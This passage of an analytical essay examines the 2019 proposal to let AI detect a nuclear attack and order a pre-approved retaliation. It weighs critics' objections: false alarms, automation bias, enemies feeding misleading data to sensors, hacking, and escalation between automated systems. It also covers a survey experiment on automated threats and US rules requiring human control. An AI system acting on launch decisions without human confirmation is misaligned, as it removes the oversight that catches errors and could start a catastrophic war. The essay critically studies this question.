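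The study partly supports Lowther and McGiffin. It argues that the ability to launch quickly helps deter Russia, which cannot assume that it would destroy American missiles in their silos. If attack-time compression removed that ability, deterrence would be weaker, but much of it would remain as long as the United States had submarines at sea and some means of communicating with them.

### What modernization would fix

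Lowther complained in his October 2019 reply to critics that the article had been made into a straw man and "burned at the stake for heresy". He rejected what he described as the arms control community's view that the new weapons posed no substantial threat to American forces or to NC3. In support, he cited one of the few unclassified studies of the command system.

Lowther cited the findings of Deptula, LaPlante and Haddick (2019), in *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that the U.S. system had suffered from "benign neglect" and that the United States could not guarantee deterrence without modernizing it on a large scale. David Deptula is a retired Air Force general, and William LaPlante had been the service's head of acquisition. The Mitchell Institute published the study with the MITRE Corporation, and its page on the study quotes them as saying that a robust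 system would convince adversaries that a surprise attack would fail.

Few dispute the neglect. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork of more than 250 components that was last significantly upgraded in the 1980s. After the Cold War, attention moved to terrorism and the government put off further work.

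But neglect is a reason to modernize, whereas Lowther and McGiffin claim that modernization will not be enough. Lowther acknowledged the difference, writing that he "largely" agreed with Deptula and colleagues but that he and McGiffin had taken an "unbounded look" at the problem. They concluded that new equipment might not save enough time, and that even a modernized system might not survive glide vehicles, stealthy cruise missiles, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse.

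Later developments partly support him. Knight-Boyle expects modernization to make NC3 more vulnerable to hackers, because the old equipment wasn't connected to the internet and so was largely safe from them. But the Pentagon is also adding warning satellites in several orbits, including some designed to track hypersonic weapons, so that it depends less on a few large ones that a former head of Strategic Command called "big, fat, juicy targets". More satellites should make the warning harder to disable and improve tracking, but they can't lengthen a missile's flight time.

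### Three remedies without AI

Before turning to artificial intelligence, Lowther and McGiffin described three other ways to deal with the lost time and admitted that each had serious drawbacks.

The United States could build a stronger second strike and plan to absorb an attack before responding. Land-based missiles would move on roads and railways, as some of Russia's do, so an enemy could not easily destroy them. This remedy is closest to what Horowitz and O'Brien had in mind. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it means accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to the arsenal and NC3. It would also require a radical change to a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

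A second possibility is pre-emption, in which the United States would improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent. Lowther and McGiffin write that "kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They call this use of nuclear weapons "antithetical to American values", though perhaps preferable to the destruction of American society. They say less about the risk that a president would misread the signs and start a nuclear war. Chambers and colleagues warn that intelligence about an enemy's intentions is often ambiguous, and that the United States could not count on destroying enough of Russia's or China's forces to prevent serious retaliation.

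The remaining option is to put adversaries under the same time pressure. The United States would place cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near their borders and coasts, and put a new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing would then have as little time to respond as the American president, and might agree to limits. Lowther and McGiffin say the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came about this way. The United States had withdrawn from that treaty two weeks before their article appeared.

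Lowther and McGiffin admit that the fear of surprise attack could be destabilizing, and that if even one nuclear power, such as China, refused to negotiate, countries would race to gain the ability to strike first. The plan would also leave Russian and Chinese officers only minutes to recognize a false alarm, and a mistake could lead to an attack on the United States. Lowther and McGiffin then turn to their fourth option, an NC3 system based on artificial intelligence.

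## Letting AI choose the nuclear response: the proposal, the objections and Lowther's later views

Under Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would decide before any attack "what response will take place for a given action". Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces to carry it out. In his October 2019 reply, Lowther described this as moving from detect-decide-direct to "decide-detect-direct".

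Suppose a president has approved one response to a few missiles aimed at Washington and a larger one to hundreds aimed at the silos. When satellites detected launches, the software would have to confirm that they were real and work out who had fired, how many missiles were coming and where they were headed. It would then order the matching strike. Although the president would have written the rule, the software would judge whether it applied, so it would have to recognize a false alarm. Lowther and McGiffin's own evidence suggests that matching the response to the attack would be difficult. If a glide vehicle can hide its target until the last seconds of flight, the system might have to pick a response without knowing what the attack was aimed at.

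Their one example of the technology is a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas. They thought such software could quickly make sense of the events of an attack and suggest responses. They don't give a design or say whether the system would run all the time or only in a crisis, or whether anyone could stop it.

### How the proposal differs from Perimeter

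The article's title refers to Dead Hand, the nickname of the Soviet system Perimeter, which kept more people involved than Lowther and McGiffin's system would have. Soviet leaders had to switch Perimeter on, and Lowther and McGiffin say the leaders would have done so only if they feared losing command of their forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership and, if it did not, passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In Field's account, three officers in the bunker would then fire small command rockets, which would cross the country and launch all the remaining missiles.

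Perimeter may still be in service. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said the system was functioning and had been improved. Klare (2020) adds in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* that, according to Russian media, the system now uses some form of AI.

Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would be "far more than" a dead man's switch, because it would assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself. Field pointed out that it could also act on a warning alone. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion, which a faulty sensor or computer chip cannot produce. Perimeter also left the launch to officers, while Lowther and McGiffin mention nobody who would confirm the order. An American copy of Perimeter would have been more cautious than their proposal, but it would have waited for the first explosion, too late to save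 missiles in silos.

### Whether critics attacked a straw man

Lowther and McGiffin hedged a good deal. They wrote that AI is "no panacea", that it has had many failures, and that nobody should dismiss experts' fear of losing control of what they build. They noted that the program AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go through repeated play, which is impossible with nuclear war. A general learning system might therefore be much harder to design than a narrow one that does limited analysis. They concluded that whether the country builds an AI system, chooses another of their options or finds a different path "is not our primary concern".

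They also wrote that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and picking a planned option, and that it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree". In this role, AI would advise the president during an attack rather than decide in the president's place. The president would still have at most six minutes, and Lowther and McGiffin admit that the shortage of time would remain a fundamental problem. That shortage was the problem they set out to solve, and only the fully automatic version solves it.

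Field's judgment that they "clearly appear to favor" AI was fair. They put it in the title and said in the opening paragraphs that the United States may need it. They gave the drawbacks of the other three options, then presented AI as an approach that "could overcome" the challenge. Lowther answered that the title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four alternatives. But Field had listed the other three and quoted the passage about predetermined responses, so he had not attacked a straw man. Field's line about the launch button left out the president's advance approval, but the AI would still have sent the order.

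Lowther had more reason to complain about O'Brien, who treated automation as the whole proposal and never mentioned that a stronger second strike was also on the list. O'Brien also objected that a Go board, unlike a war, contains no ambiguity about where the pieces are, although Lowther and McGiffin had themselves contrasted Go with nuclear conflict. Lowther exaggerated in return when he complained that critics accused him of wanting to hand nuclear decisions to devices such as the Amazon Echo. He was probably thinking of O'Brien's joke heading "Alexa, Start a Target Packet", but the passage under it supports using AI to sort intelligence.

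### The objections and Lowther's replies

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea in September 2019. He told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command gave him pause. Klare reports that he answered the claim that America needs a dead hand with "No. We do not."

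Many critics cited Stanislav Petrov. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system registered five incoming missiles. Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly decided that the signal was an error and reported a false alarm. Horowitz told Field that a future Petrov might not use his own judgment, or might not exist. The first worry is about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgment or other evidence. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without corroborating evidence. In simulations they believed it without any, then told the researchers that there had been some.

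Lowther replied that people are also "deeply flawed" and make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. He thought it unreasonable to demand that AI be perfect. He wrote that the country had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, and that AI would need the same. He is right to judge AI against human performance, but layers help only if one can catch another's error, and every check takes time. The automatic version would save time by removing the person most likely to catch a mistake.

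Horowitz also pointed out that developers usually train AI on large sets of examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to rely on simulations. As an example of what can go wrong, Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. In October, Lowther did not answer the point about data, though he and McGiffin had partly conceded it when they wrote about Go.

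O'Brien's best objection was about the data the system would receive. Before a crisis, an enemy has good reason to flood American sensors with misleading data, and once fighting starts it can destroy the sensors and the networks behind them. The software may start a nuclear war by mistake if it treats missing data as a sign of attack, but may fail in the situation it was built for if it ignores the gap. Lowther did not answer this objection, and an AI system would be exposed to the same cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse that he saw as threats to a modernized network.

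O'Brien also quoted a 1970s IBM training document, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". Lowther could have replied that the president would answer for the responses approved in advance, though that would leave open who was responsible if the software mistook a false alarm for an attack. Instead he predicted that competition with Russia and China, which he called "unencumbered by Western values", might force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders now reject. He may be right, but his prediction doesn't answer the objection about responsibility.

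Klare raised another danger in April 2020, after Lowther's reply. If several countries automated their command systems, one country's software could misread another's movements and order preparations to retaliate. The other side's software would respond in kind, and the exchange would escalate to war before anyone could intervene. He compared this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

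### What better AI changes

Some of these objections depended on the limits of AI in 2019. Shanahan spoke of "the immaturity of technology today", and O'Brien doubted that software that struggled with clear data could cope with ambiguous data. Lowther answered that these limits would not necessarily exist "one, five, or ten years hence", and he was largely right. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that recent advances could easily make it seem technically credible that a state had automated nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Shanahan still considered language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, so his objection about brittleness is weaker now.

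Other objections remain however good the AI is. A more capable model may need fewer examples to reason about an attack, but nobody can test it on a real one. It also cannot get data from a satellite that the enemy has destroyed. Automation bias could get worse, because people have better reasons to trust a system that is usually right. Klare quotes a prediction from a 2018 RAND study that commanders would treat an AI system's suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers.

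Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning software is harder to understand than a rule-based system like Perimeter, and that hackers could attack either. In their 2025 paper, they cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

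### Lowther's later views

On March 28, 2024, Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in War on the Rocks with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". The title suggests that they still held their position, though Lowther had said the 2019 title was meant to attract readers.

Later that year Lowther took a different position in a NATO-affiliated journal. Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, cite the 2019 article on attack-time compression and warn that hypersonic weapons leave European leaders especially little time. But they write that the "only viable option may be" a secure second strike, in which a government would ride out the attack, find out whether the weapons were conventional or nuclear, and then respond. They discuss AI in drones but do not propose letting it launch nuclear weapons.

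This agrees with the 2019 account of the problem, but not with the AI remedy. A government that intends to absorb the first strike doesn't need software to respond before the warheads land. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin listed absorbing the strike as an alternative to AI. The two positions would be consistent if Lowther now wanted a last-resort system for use after the leadership had been killed, which would be much closer to Perimeter. But Cimbala and Lowther describe no such system. They were also writing for NATO readers, and may not have meant their advice as a complete plan for the United States.

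Lowther and McGiffin also discussed the subject with a co-host in *AI in NC3*, an undated podcast episode from their institute, the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. They considered a proposal to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command with methods like those used in civilian nuclear power. The episode notes cover human factors, possible benefits and risks, and relations with China, but contain no call for automatic launch.

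### An experiment on automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin assumed that an adversary would be less likely to attack if it was sure of a response. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea, that a threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country, but a computer will not unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the decision to a computer therefore gives up some of his ability to back down.

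The researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. This warning did not mention nuclear use. In a second version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some respondents read that Putin would order the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. The members of Parliament read both nuclear threats, in random order.

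In the first survey, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when he kept control. The description of the automated threat stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. When the researchers removed this sentence for the second survey, respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

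The legislators' average answers were less clear-cut:

| | No explicit nuclear threat | Putin decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made legislators about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Putin, but the small differences in the two chances they estimated were not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

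The experiment gives Lowther and McGiffin limited support. Automation made some people more cautious, but the legislators, who are closest to the people a real threat would have to convince, didn't find the automated threat more believable. The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was active. A real government would struggle to prove that without revealing how the system worked, and might be bluffing. The experiment also concerned a Russian threat made to protect a conquest, while Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States. In 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz advised NATO countries not to automate launch and recommended stronger second-strike forces for nuclear-armed states, much as Cimbala and Lowther had.

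### American policy on human control

The United States has moved away from the automatic version of the 2019 proposal. In a 2022 United Nations working paper that Shanahan cites, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

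Congress put a similar principle into the defense policy act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638, as reproduced by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic system would conflict with this policy even if the president had approved every response, because no person would act to carry out the order. But the section doesn't ban any particular system. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

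Military leaders have described a similar division of labor. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it "subordinate" to human authority. Shanahan wrote that September that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worried more about AI in ordinary intelligence work, which could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing. In June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continued on uses such as protecting NC3 from hackers.

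A firmer rule is now before Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. The launch ban would rule out the automatic version of the 2019 proposal, but probably not an AI adviser that recommended a response to the president. The ban was not yet law in mid-October, when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

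In September, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, two longtime supporters of a ban, also wrote to President Trump asking him to obtain a new commitment from China's President Xi, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had reached his agreement with Biden less than two years earlier. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.
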